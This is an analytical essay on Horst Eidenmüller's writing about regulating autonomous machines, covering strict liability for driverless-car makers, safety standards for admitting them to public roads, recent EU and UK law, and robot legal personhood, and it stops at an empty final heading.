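# Horst Eidenmüller on regulating autonomous machines: accident liability, safety standards and robot personhood

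## What problem did Eidenmüller set out to solve, and how does he approach it?

Horst Eidenmüller is a Munich-born legal scholar who has held a chair in commercial law at Oxford since 2015. According to his University of Oxford faculty biography, *Horst Eidenmüller*, he works mainly on contract law, company and bankruptcy law, and dispute resolution, using economic and empirical methods.

Since 2016 he has also written about autonomous machines, which no human controls as they act and whose conduct their makers cannot fully foresee. His usual example is the driverless car. He asks who should pay when such a machine hurts someone, how safe it must be before it may legally operate among people, and whether the law should ever treat it as a person.

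Eidenmüller spoke in Munich in April 2016 about who is liable for the products of artificial intelligence, and on 9 June that year he gave his inaugural lecture at Oxford on the wider subject of robots and the law. The lecture became an article, *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans* (2017), in the *Zeitschrift für Europäisches Privatrecht* (ZEuP), a German journal of European private law. *Machine Performance and Human Failure* (2018) began as a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog in November 2018 and grew into a full paper with the same main title (2019) in the *Journal of Business & Technology Law*. Eidenmüller and Gerhard Wagner, a private-law scholar at Humboldt University of Berlin, reprinted both papers as the second and third chapters of their book *Law by Algorithm* (2021). They updated the citations but did not change the substance.

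### Machines in a law made for people

Humans have always made law for humans, and the law has treated machines as property. This works well enough while a person operates the machine, because courts can judge that person's conduct. An autonomous machine has a maker and an owner, but nobody is operating it when an accident happens. Eidenmüller thinks the first decisions about how to regulate these machines matter a great deal, because such decisions tend to set a course that is hard to change later.

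In 2017 Eidenmüller uses the word "robot", which he defines as "embodied AI". Such a robot has a sensor or some other input, an algorithm that controls it, and a means of acting on the outside world. Google's test car of the time fits this definition well. A rotating device on the roof sent out 64 laser beams, which the car used to build a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. Software then chose a manoeuvre, and the steering and brakes carried it out. The definition fits some of his other examples less well. He also treats software that picks investments or sorts documents for a lawsuit as a robot, although it has no body. In the second paper he prefers "autonomous machines", which covers these cases better.

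Such machines are awkward for the law because they learn. Eidenmüller describes smart robots as, to some extent, "unpredictable by design". In conventional software, an engineer writes each rule and can later point to the line that produced a bad result. With machine learning, engineers supply large numbers of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal settings until its outputs fit them. The system may then keep adapting to new data. In a self-driving car, no engineer has written a rule for a cyclist carrying a ladder across a junction at dusk. The maker can test the car on thousands of odd scenes, but cannot list in advance what it will do in all of them.

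Foresight matters because liability for accidents often depends on what someone should have foreseen. If a courier's brakes fail and her bicycle knocks down a pedestrian, he has no contract with her or the bicycle's manufacturer, so any claim would be in tort, the law that makes one party compensate another for harm outside a contract. Under fault-based liability (negligence), the courier pays only if she took less care than the law requires, for example by ignoring grinding brakes for a week. Under strict liability, she pays even if a mechanic had checked the brakes that morning. The pedestrian may also claim against the manufacturer. He usually has to show that the bicycle was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the law requires of a product, perhaps because the brake cable was too thin. He does not have to show that anyone at the factory was careless.

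If the bicycle were a driverless car, there would be no courier. The parties who might be liable would be an owner who may have been at home, a carmaker that could not have foreseen this particular manoeuvre, and possibly a separate firm that supplied the software. Eidenmüller would hold the carmaker strictly liable.

### The five theses

Eidenmüller condenses the 2017 article into five claims:

1. Rules for robots must fit the particular robot and its context, and lawmakers therefore need a thorough understanding of the small-scale and large-scale effects of its behaviour.
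2. Existing legal categories, with some refinement, can sensibly apply to robots and regulate them.
3. The "deep normative structure" of a society shapes its robot law.
4. If that structure is utilitarian, the law should, in the not too distant future, treat smart robots like humans. They should have legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties) and the power to own property and make contracts.
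5. The case against treating robots like humans rests on epistemological and ontological arguments. These concern whether machines can think, which he denies, and what it means to be human.

Eidenmüller opposes robot personhood in the article. His claim about utilitarian societies can be mistaken for a recommendation, but it is conditional and he rejects the condition. In a footnote he dismisses utilitarianism as "a much disgraced legal philosophy". By 2021 he had also become more doubtful about the timing, and he and Wagner did not expect robots to have legal personality soon.

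### What driverless cars change

To show why rules must fit the machine, Eidenmüller works through the effects of the self-driving car, starting with accidents. Writing in 2017, he put road deaths at about 1.3 million a year worldwide, and he attributed roughly 90% of fatal accidents to human fault, 9% to environmental conditions and less than 1% to technical defects. He took those shares from a 2013 brochure by Germany's Federal Statistical Office, and they may not hold for the worldwide total he applied them to, because roads and vehicles differ a good deal between countries. A car that removes the driver's errors may also introduce new ones. He mentions two cases from 2016: a Google car that ran into a bus in California, and a Tesla in self-driving mode whose sensors missed a lorry in Florida, killing the man at the wheel.

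He also expects gains in mobility and time. People with disabilities and elderly people could travel alone, and everyone could get back the time they spend driving, which he puts at more than four years for an average person. He hopes that car-sharing will reduce the number of cars, and with it congestion and emissions.

Early evidence suggests that sharing cars will not reduce traffic by itself. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that its cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive. Taxis with human drivers also run empty, so the figure does not show that driverless ones are worse.

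One drawback is that taxi and bus drivers lose work. Another is that an attacker who gets into the software shared by networked cars could disable or misdirect a whole fleet at once, whereas a drunk driver endangers the people near one car. Eidenmüller therefore sees a higher risk of very large accidents, though he expects small ones to be rare.

So even for cars, one rule is not enough. Compensating crash victims does not help a bus driver who has lost their job, and a rule that works well for single collisions may fail when thousands of cars malfunction in the same minute. Other machines raise different issues. Eidenmüller mentions prototypes of tiny medical robots that travel through the blood to a tumour. Unlike a pedestrian hit by a car, the patient has a doctor and has presumably agreed to the treatment. He also cites Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied 150,000 American felony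 cases and found that release decisions based on machine predictions could cut the jail population by 25% with no rise in crime, or cut crime by 20% with the same number of people in jail. With software like that, the worry is about liberty and fair treatment rather than physical injury.

Eidenmüller examines no other machine as fully as the car, and a second detailed example would have helped. He shows that driverless cars have many peculiar effects, but this doesn't establish that each kind of robot needs its own law. In the 2018 blog post, he himself extends strict liability from cars to machines that diagnose and treat patients. The sensible reading of his thesis is that lawmakers should study a machine's effects first, and may then find that an old rule fits a new machine.

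### Two forecasts, nine years on

The lecture drew some of its urgency from a prediction that robots would take a third of jobs in traditional professions by 2025. The University of Oxford's announcement of the event, *Inaugural Lectures*, opens with this prediction. In the article, Eidenmüller cites a 2015 piece on the technology news site TechCrunch for it, which is thin support for so large a claim. The 2021 reprint kept the figure. By the end of 2025, software had taken over many professional tasks, but robots had taken far fewer than a third of the jobs in law, medicine or accountancy.

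In 2017 Eidenmüller predicted that about 75% of cars on the road would be self-driving in 20 to 25 years, or between 2037 and 2042, so it is too early to tell whether he was right. He relied on a 2015 book by Jerry Kaplan, who presented the figure as the consensus of experts.

The fleets are growing fast from a very low base. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). The International Energy Agency forecasts up to three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035, The Straits Times reports in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Even three million would be less than 0.3% of the world's well over a billion cars, two years before Eidenmüller's window opens. Privately owned driverless cars would add to that number. But people keep cars for many years, and even if every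 new car sold from 2035 onwards drove itself, the old ones would take a long time to disappear, so 75% by 2042 looks very unlikely.

Little of Eidenmüller's legal argument depends on either number, because even one driverless car on a public road raises the question of who pays for an accident.

### The deep normative structure

Eidenmüller's most distinctive idea is that technical knowledge cannot settle these questions, because the answers depend on a society's basic moral outlook. In *Robots' Legal Personality* (2017), a short University of Oxford blog post, he calls this outlook the deep normative structure and defines it as the "shared value judgments and conceptions that shape the social fabric" of a society.

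He most often contrasts the utilitarian and Kantian outlooks. A utilitarian wants the rules that produce the greatest total well-being. Economists and many lawyers use a more workable version, welfarism, in which they add up costs and benefits, usually in money, and choose the rule with the best balance. A follower of Immanuel Kant holds that people have a standing that no sum of benefits to others can outweigh. Eidenmüller borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's image of rights as "trumps" that an individual can play against the majority.

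Welfarists and Kantians could judge the bail software very differently. For a welfarist, cutting crime by 20% without using more jail places is an almost decisive argument for it. A Kantian could accept those figures and still object that a defendant is owed a judgment by a person who can weigh the case and give reasons. Eidenmüller's own position in 2017 is a little mixed. He welcomes automated judging because it is accurate and improves access to justice, which are largely welfarist grounds, but ends the article deeply sceptical that machines can handle difficult value judgments.

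Two years later, he set out a more settled view in *Machine Performance and Human Failure*. He grants that welfare economics is a good language for discussing the risks and opportunities of new technology, and that legal doctrine already reflects it. But he thinks welfarism on its own promises more than its calculations can deliver and ignores the categorical difference between humans and machines on which Western legal systems rest. He proposes a "humanistic approach", in which human rights, human weakness and fair distribution limit the pursuit of welfare. These limits are stricter in some jurisdictions than in others.

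In the 2018 blog post, Eidenmüller argues that the moral outlook largely determines how safe a machine must be before people allow it on their roads and in their hospitals, but has much less influence on who should pay for accidents, since a welfarist and a Kantian could both support strict liability.

Eidenmüller gives no method for finding out what a society's deep normative structure is. This is a difficulty, since most countries mix different outlooks. The same state may use cost-benefit analysis for road safety and refuse to apply it to torture. Without an independent test, it is easy to infer the outlook from the laws and then use it to explain those same laws.

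### Will states compete for robots?

Eidenmüller predicts that states will struggle to agree on common rules because their outlooks differ, so robot law will vary from place to place. He also expects states to want investment in AI and to shape their laws to attract it. He had studied this kind of regulatory competition for years in other areas of law. He expects "utilitarian states" to pass the most robot-friendly laws, which will put pressure on the rest to follow. He does not name any such state.

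Events in the summer of 2026 only partly support his view. Huang (2026) reports in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* that American regulators were considering whether to drop steering-wheel requirements for fully driverless vehicles, while China was moving a mandatory national safety standard through its approval process. The Chinese standard covers cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a human, as well as cars that need no human within set conditions. The two largest markets were taking different approaches, yet suppliers told Huang that the changes could speed up the arrival of robotaxis. This suggests that a binding standard can favour robots as much as a looser rule does. It is also unclear which country would count as utilitarian.

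Europe fits the part about pressure better. Tuoi Tre News' *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) reports that robotaxis were already booming in the United States and China when the European Union prepared to speed up its own rollout in June 2026. This timing is what one would expect if Europe feared being left behind, but it does not prove that fear was the motive.

The main evidence against him came later the same month, on 24 June, when the United Nations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. The Straits Times notes that fragmented national rules had worried manufacturers. Eidenmüller leaves out this concern, though a company that sells the same car in fifty countries would rather pass one set of tests than fifty. The UN rules cover matters such as testing, safety audits, monitoring and data recording. National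 and European law still determines who compensates an injured pedestrian, and states have much more room to differ there.

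## Who should pay when a driverless car causes an accident?

Eidenmüller asks which rule a lawmaker starting from scratch should choose, not what today's courts would decide. He considers five answers to who should pay: nobody, the carmaker, the maker of the AI component, the owner, or the car itself. The last would require the law to treat the car as a person.

If nobody is liable, the injured pedestrian bears the loss. Carmakers then have no reason to count accidents among their costs, so they build too many cars and sell them too cheaply. Eidenmüller adds that people would be very reluctant to buy or use autonomous cars under this rule. The first effect increases sales and the second reduces them. He does not say which is stronger, but neither justifies leaving victims without compensation.

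Eidenmüller argues that the carmaker should pay because it develops and uses the AI, knows the technology well and can weigh its risks against its benefits. As evidence, he cites Google, which very quickly worked out why its test car had hit a bus in California.

The maker of the AI component is a more serious alternative to the carmaker as the party that should pay. Suppose a car fails to brake because a supplier's camera wrongly registered the road as empty and the carmaker's software gave the camera's data priority over the radar's. A court would find it hard to determine which firm caused the crash. Eidenmüller argues that the carmaker controls how the parts work together, and is therefore probably the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce expected accident costs at the lowest cost. If everyone affected could bargain at no cost, they would agree to make that party liable.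 Pedestrians cannot bargain with carmakers in advance, so the law has to assign liability instead. The victim would claim only from the carmaker, which could then recover the money from its supplier under their contract.

This describes a traditional carmaker better than it describes Waymo, which fits its driving system into cars that other companies build. In Waymo's case, the firm that writes the software has the most control over accidents. Eidenmüller's principle still works, but it would make that firm liable instead of the carmaker.

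Eidenmüller offers little separate argument against making the owner the main defendant, but a reason follows from his case for holding the carmaker liable. An owner can replace worn tyres and install updates, but cannot change how the car drives.

Since a carmaker might go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid, Eidenmüller would require manufacturers to buy product liability insurance. He also thought the market was already moving toward manufacturer liability. Late in 2015, Volvo announced that it would take responsibility for the actions of its self-driving cars, which he read as a signal of confidence that put pressure on competitors. The signal is credible because the promise would be expensive for a firm with an unsafe car. But a company can withdraw such a promise, and one announcement is weak evidence of a trend.

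### Why strict liability?

Eidenmüller gives two reasons for making the carmaker pay whether or not it was careless. First, courts would struggle to decide how much care is enough for such a new and complex product. Second, a negligence rule does not control the maker's activity level, meaning the number of cars it produces and sells.

Suppose a carmaker can spend x euros per car on safety, for instance on better sensors and more testing. The probability that the car injures a bystander at some point in its life is p(x), which falls as spending rises, and the harm from an accident is h. Care is efficient when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents, is as low as possible. Let h be €1,000,000, with three levels of care to choose from:

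| Care per car (x) | Accident probability p(x) | Expected harm p(x)h | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0.5% | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| €1,000 | 0.2% | €2,000 | €3,000 |
| €2,500 | 0.1% | €1,000 | €3,500 |

Spending €1,000 is efficient. Going up to €2,500 would cost another €1,500 and prevent only €1,000 of expected harm.

Under negligence, a well-informed court requires the carmaker to spend €1,000 per car on safety. The carmaker complies, because it then owes nothing for accidents, whereas spending nothing would expose it to €5,000 in expected damages. But each car still causes €2,000 of expected harm, which victims bear and the price leaves out. If the car costs €30,000 to build before any spending on safety, and competition keeps prices down to cost, it sells for €31,000. Someone who values it at €32,000 will buy it even though its full cost to society is €33,000, so too many cars end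 up on the road.

Suppose the court mistakenly requires carmakers to spend €2,500 per car on care. A carmaker that still spends €1,000 is then negligent and must also pay for its accidents, which brings its expected cost to €3,000. Complying costs €2,500, so the carmaker takes the excessive care, which wastes €500 per car.

Strict liability avoids both errors. The carmaker bears x + p(x)h whatever it does, so it seeks the lowest total itself and settles on €1,000. The price rises to €33,000, and the buyer who values the car at €32,000 does not buy it. The court only has to establish that the car caused the accident and how large the harm was. Otherwise, it would have to judge questions such as whether sensors should detect black ice and how much a manufacturer should test a modified material (Shavell 2019, *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*).

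### Who pays for an extra kilometre?

Strict liability can add the cost of accidents to the price of a car, but the buyer pays that price only once and then decides how much to use the car. Eidenmüller admits this is a gap in his proposal.

Suppose every kilometre causes two cents of expected harm. A taxi that drives 100,000 km in a year then causes €2,000 of expected harm and a private car that drives 10,000 km causes €200, but neither owner pays for the harm from an extra kilometre. The taxi firm will therefore accept a trip that earns it one cent per kilometre after its other costs, even though the trip causes two cents of expected harm per kilometre. If both owners paid the same price for their cars, the private owner also subsidises the taxi firm.

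Eidenmüller suggests two remedies. One is to make owners share liability according to how they use their cars. The other is to sell each car with liability insurance whose premium depends on the manufacturer, the model and how the owner uses it. He points to "black box" insurance, in which a device records how far, when, where and how someone drives. A driverless car's speed and cornering depend on its maker's software, so its insurer would mainly need the distance, the roads and the times of day. In the example, a premium of two cents per kilometre would close the gap.

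Insurance looks like the better remedy, because when liability is shared, the firm that can improve the software pays only part of the cost of accidents. In the table above, a carmaker that paid for only 30% of the harm would pay €1,500 in total if it spent nothing on safety and €1,600 if it spent €1,000, so it would spend nothing unless buyers insisted on a safer car.

Carmakers might also close the gap without any help from the law. Shavell argues that a strictly liable manufacturer would charge customers by the mile because they would pay less overall that way. If the purchase price covers all future accidents, customers will take trips that are worth $100 to them but add $375 to the manufacturer's expected liability, and the manufacturer has to raise the price to cover them. With a mileage fee, customers skip those trips. A robotaxi company that runs its own fleet and pays for its own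 accidents already has a reason to consider the expected accident costs of every mile. The gap is therefore mainly a problem for cars sold for a single upfront price.

### The defect requirement

Under Eidenmüller's version of strict liability, the victim still has to prove that the car was defective. He mentions this condition almost in passing, but it is a more serious problem for his argument. A defect is simple enough to prove if a brake cable snaps. If the car misjudged a cyclist's speed, the court has to apply what is in effect a standard of conduct, deciding how well the car should have driven by comparing it with a careful human or with other machines.

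The defect requirement makes both errors possible again. If courts decide that a car with €1,000 of safety measures has no defect, its maker does not pay for the remaining €2,000 of harm, and the car's price does not include it. If courts require €2,500 of safety measures, carmakers will provide them. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz note in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2022) that some scholars regard European product liability as in fact fault-based because it requires a defect. Eidenmüller's economic reasons support liability for every accident that the car causes, so his proposal would be stronger without the defect requirement.

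He also leaves out the victims' own behaviour. A pedestrian who steps into the road while reading a message could have prevented the accident more easily than any engineer. The law can deal with this by reducing careless victims' compensation, but that does not affect how often people walk or cycle along busy roads. In the short paper *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Wagner cites Shavell's 1980 result that no ordinary liability rule gives both sides the right incentives for care and for the amount of activity. Injurers have no incentive to limit their activity under negligence, and victims have none under strict liability with a defence against careless victims. The missing incentive for victims matters less when injuries are serious, since few people will cycle more because they would be compensated for a broken leg.

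### When two driverless cars collide

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, raises a harder objection. He imagines a future in which all cars are driverless and every accident involves two of them, with equal harm to each. He assumes that travellers are strangers who choose their cars and mileage independently and care only about average gains and losses. He also assumes that buyers know how safe each model is, and that manufacturers compete and can observe how far each car travels.

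A traveller in this model gets a benefit b(y) from travelling y miles and pays x for a car, where a higher x buys more safety. Others travel Y miles in cars with safety X. The number of close encounters rises with both mileages, and the chance that an encounter becomes a crash is q(x, X). With k as a constant and h as the harm to each car, the traveller who bears only their own losses maximises:

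b(y) − x − k·y·Y·q(x, X)·h

Each crash damages two cars, so society loses 2h. To find the best choice for society, we therefore replace h with 2h in the traveller's calculation.

Shavell gives an example in which a crash does $25,000 of harm to each of two people's cars. The cars meet 50 times a year, with a 0.3% chance of a crash each time. For an extra $1,000, one owner could buy a safer car that cuts the chance to 0.25%, which means 0.025 fewer crashes a year. This would reduce the total harm by $1,250, so the purchase is worthwhile for society. But without liability, the owner would save only $625 and so does not buy the safer car.

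Shavell concludes that strict manufacturer liability, which many commentators recommend, would produce the same safety and the same excessive mileage as no liability at all. The maker of my car pays for your damage and charges me for it through a mileage fee, while the maker of your car pays for my damage. I still face $25,000 per crash, as I would if nobody were liable. Carmakers would still build fairly safe cars, because buyers want to avoid their own losses, but the cars would be less safe than would be efficient.

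In this model, negligence even does better on safety. A manufacturer that must compensate the other car's occupants only if its own car falls below the efficient standard will meet that standard, although people still travel too much. This reverses part of the usual case for strict liability, but only if courts know the efficient standard, and Shavell doubts that they do.

Shavell proposes strict liability to the state. The manufacturer pays $25,000 to the government, and the victims receive none of it, so they rely on their own insurance. Each traveller now faces the full $50,000, partly through the mileage fee and partly through their own loss. Both would prefer to hide the crash, but Shavell expects the cars to record it automatically.

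Wagner calls the idea of paying the state "so outlandish" that lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He still thinks the theory deserves an answer, because if it is right, liability systems have developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years.

The result depends heavily on the type of accident. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm, so a carmaker that has to pay for that harm bears almost the full cost of the accident. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability, with a defence for when the victim was careless, may work tolerably well in such cases. Eidenmüller's proposal is therefore strongest for accidents that injure people outside cars, and much weaker for collisions between driverless cars.

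The exchange also gives reason to doubt Eidenmüller's view that the choice of liability rule hardly depends on a society's moral outlook. In a 2018 post on the University of Oxford law blog, he argues that welfarists can accept strict liability because of its effects on care and activity. He thinks a Kantian probably has no strong view but might lean towards strict liability because it protects human safety. It may mean fewer driverless cars and so slightly less choice, but he thinks this matters less, and no fundamental right is at stake. His view is plausible for the choice between strict liability and negligence, but much less so for the question of who receives the money. A welfarist could agree that the money should go to the state if this prevented more accidents, whereas many Kantians would say that whoever injures a person owes that person something.

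### Hospitals

In a post on the University of Oxford blog, Eidenmüller proposes holding the owners of autonomous medical machines strictly liable, rather than the manufacturers. He does not explain why he treats these machines differently from cars. Possible reasons are that a hospital decides which machine to buy and how often to use it, and that the patient knows whom to sue. Still, if a carmaker is liable because it controls the technology, the company that builds a diagnostic machine should be liable too.

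*Liability for Artificial Intelligence* supports this objection. In it, Wagner calls a European Parliament draft's focus on the liability of AI users misguided, because manufacturers play the central role in determining how safe an AI system is.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, show when making the user liable can work. In their model, a professional such as a doctor buys a prediction from an AI company and then decides whether to think further about the case. If she judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly, making her strictly liable is enough, because she will pay more for a better algorithm and this gives the company the right incentive to improve it. If she overrates the algorithm, the company has too little incentive to invest in it. If the company is strictly liable instead, the doctor no longer has a reason to use her own judgement. They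 find that a negligence rule with a minimum quality for the algorithm generally works best.

Eidenmüller is considering more autonomous machines, which leave less human judgement to protect. With these machines, the main danger is that hospitals overestimate what they buy, which is a reason to hold the manufacturer liable.

### The law at the end of 2026

In 2017 Eidenmüller said that his solution largely matched the European Union's 1985 product liability directive, except that the directive also made component manufacturers liable. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It expressly includes software, whether a firm sells it separately or builds it into a car.

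The victim still has to prove a defect, but the new European Union rules make this easier. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Courts also have to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and a carmaker that controls the software can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

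A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence could matter a great deal for machines that learn, because a carmaker may not have to pay for a software flaw that no test could have revealed at the time. Countries may depart from this rule. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland excludes the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

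Component makers remain liable alongside the carmaker, and a victim can claim the full amount from either. Eidenmüller wanted a single defendant, which would simplify lawsuits. But he combined this with compulsory insurance for manufacturers, which the directive does not require. Without that insurance, a second defendant is useful protection for the victim if the carmaker goes bankrupt.

Countries are putting the new directive into national law at different speeds. Less than four months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Germany has since joined them, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on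 older national rules.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm, but it abandoned the plan in 2025. The directive concerned claims based on fault, so its withdrawal matters less for someone suing a carmaker over a defect than for someone suing a business that used AI carelessly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

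Establishing a manufacturer's responsibility can take years, as an American case shows. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo in Florida while its driver was reaching for his phone. More than six years later, in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds at fault and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. This car had a driver to share the blame, which a driverless car would not.

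Britain has a way to spare victims this wait. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first, without proof of fault or defect, though it can pay less if the victim was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, including the manufacturer. The insurer and carmaker may still argue about defects, but the victim has already been paid. Insurers can also charge owners by distance, which would close Eidenmüller's mileage gap.

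## How safe must a machine be, and should humans be held to its standard?

Liability rules determine who pays after an accident. In *Machine Performance and Human Failure*, Eidenmüller considers when lawmakers should treat a machine as safe enough to operate among people, which he calls its "admission to practice". He also considers whether courts, once machines outperform people, should judge a human who causes an accident by what a machine would have done.

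### When is a machine safe enough?

In his 2018 post for the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Law and Autonomous Systems Series*, Eidenmüller notes that experts have considered requiring driverless cars to be 10%, 90% or even 99.9% safer than human drivers. On a simple welfarist calculation, the law should admit driverless cars even if their accident costs are only slightly lower than those of human drivers. The same calculation seems to imply a ban on human driving, because human drivers would cause accidents that machines would have avoided.

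Eidenmüller replies that this calculation leaves out things that are hard to measure. People enjoy driving, and they may enjoy it less when driverless cars surround them. He thinks the calculation has no clear result because nobody knows how much this pleasure is worth. That is a fair objection to a ban, but even a welfarist need not support one. Suppose a woman would pay €300 a year for the pleasure of driving, and her driving causes €200 more harm to others than a driverless car would. A welfarist would let her drive and charge her the €200.

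Eidenmüller also worries about privacy and liberty. Developers need personal data to train driverless cars, and the cars collect more as they travel. Human drivers have to adapt to the machines around them, and he thinks having our freedom limited by machines is very different from having it limited by other people. In the 2019 paper, he also considers distributive justice. A farm worker with an old car might lose from a change that benefits city commuters, even if the total gain is larger than the loss. But distributive concerns can also favour driverless cars, since pedestrians suffer many of the injuries that human drivers cause.

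These are good reasons to care about more than the number of accidents, but they don't show that a car must be much safer than a human driver before the law allows it on the road. A car that is 90% safer can collect just as much data as one that is 10% safer, and data protection law is a better remedy for that than a stricter safety standard.

Eidenmüller's main argument for a strict safety standard rests on the difference between humans and machines. People have rights that a gain in total welfare cannot override. We have to accept some danger from other people because we cannot avoid living among them, whereas machines share our roads only because we decided to let them. He therefore sees nothing wrong with requiring machines to be much safer than people.

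This argument works better for walking than for driving, because the state also decides which humans may drive. It tests and licenses them, revokes some licences, and lets 17-year-olds drive although it knows that they crash more often than their parents. If a machine drove as well as a newly licensed teenager, the state would need a further reason to keep it off the road. Eidenmüller shows that a stricter standard for machines is consistent with a humanistic outlook, but he doesn't say how much stricter it should be or what society would give up for it.

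### The price of waiting

If human drivers caused 1,000 deaths a year in a country, replacing them all with machines that are 10% safer would reduce deaths to 900. Each year of delay would therefore mean 100 more deaths.

If the country waits ten years, until the machines are 90% safer, 1,000 more people die in the meantime. The delay is still worthwhile if the early machines would never have improved, because the better machines save another 800 lives a year and make up the loss in 15 months. But if the early machines would have become just as safe in the same ten years, waiting saves no one. The case for waiting therefore depends largely on whether early admission slows improvement or speeds it up.

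In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. They assumed that putting driverless cars on the road early speeds up their improvement, because the software learns from the miles the cars drive. In one scenario, consumers can buy driverless cars from 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves found no scenario in which waiting for large safety gains led to fewer deaths in the long run, though in some the totals were similar.

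The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The 2020 starting date has passed without any such car on sale. Developers can also keep improving their software during a delay, using simulation and road tests with safety drivers on board. Kalra herself thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the research.

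Eidenmüller has no direct answer to these numbers. Driving pleasure weighs very little against half a million lives, and people who die while regulators wait have rights too. His best reply would be that the machines may kill people who would otherwise have lived. In the example above, they might prevent 400 deaths caused by drunk and tired drivers but kill 300 other people, perhaps because their sensors misread someone pushing a bicycle. A welfarist would count this as 100 lives saved, but a Kantian could object that the state has no right to sacrifice 300 people for 400 others.

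The objection is weaker if everyone's risk falls, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be and each person has a reason to accept the machines. It is much stronger if cyclists, say, face a higher risk so that motorists can be safer. This suggests a different rule from the one Eidenmüller defends. Lawmakers could allow a machine that is only modestly safer overall, provided it doesn't make the roads more dangerous for any group.

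### Proving that a car is safe

A safety threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a car has reached it. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far.

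A small improvement is especially hard to prove. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, slightly below the American figure, and would cause N deaths over the test distance. A fleet that is 10% safer would cause about 0.9N deaths, with a random variation of about √(0.9N). For 95% confidence, the gap of 0.1N must be at least 1.645 times that variation. This requires an N of about 244, or about 24 billion miles of driving.

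So no regulator could establish before release that a car reduces deaths by 10%. A regulator could instead rely on injuries, which are far more common, or allow the cars on the road in stages. It could also require a larger reduction in deaths, which takes fewer miles to prove, so even a welfarist has some reason to demand a much safer car.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires British ministers to issue safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall. A careful and competent driver is sober, awake and within the speed limit. This standard is therefore higher than the average driver's record, which includes drunk drivers' crashes, but still well below near-perfection. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in summer 2025. It planned to allow small pilots of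 passenger services from spring 2026 and to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

Waymo publishes more about its cars' mileage than its competitors do. The IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, cites Waymo's own figures for 2024: 20.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and about 5 million in Los Angeles.

In its safety studies, Waymo compared its crashes per mile with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars in the same areas. It gave more weight to the places where its own cars drove most and adjusted for injuries that nobody had reported to the police. It counted every crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it. The method is reasonable, but the human drivers in the comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Any advantage would probably be smaller against a careful,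 competent driver in a new car. Waymo's mileage is also well under 1% of the 24 billion miles in the calculation above, so the data are much better evidence about injuries than about deaths.

Waymo also did the analysis itself. The IIHS notes that other companies with highly automated vehicles publish few or no mileage figures, and that no national rule requires them to. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate a company's crash rate from its crash count.

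An average safety record can also hide a specific weakness. For example, a good record on city streets is weak evidence of how well a car handles roadworks at freeway speed. A regulator can therefore approve cars for one kind of road at a time and withdraw approval only for the kinds where they fail.

A good enough safety record would ease much of the dispute over whether to allow driverless cars on the road. If they caused 90% fewer injuries than human drivers, a welfarist would allow them, and so would most people who want machines to be much safer than humans. Crash data could also show whether the cars put cyclists or children at greater risk. But a welfarist and a Kantian could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the law should pressure people to give up driving.

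### Should drivers have to match the machine?

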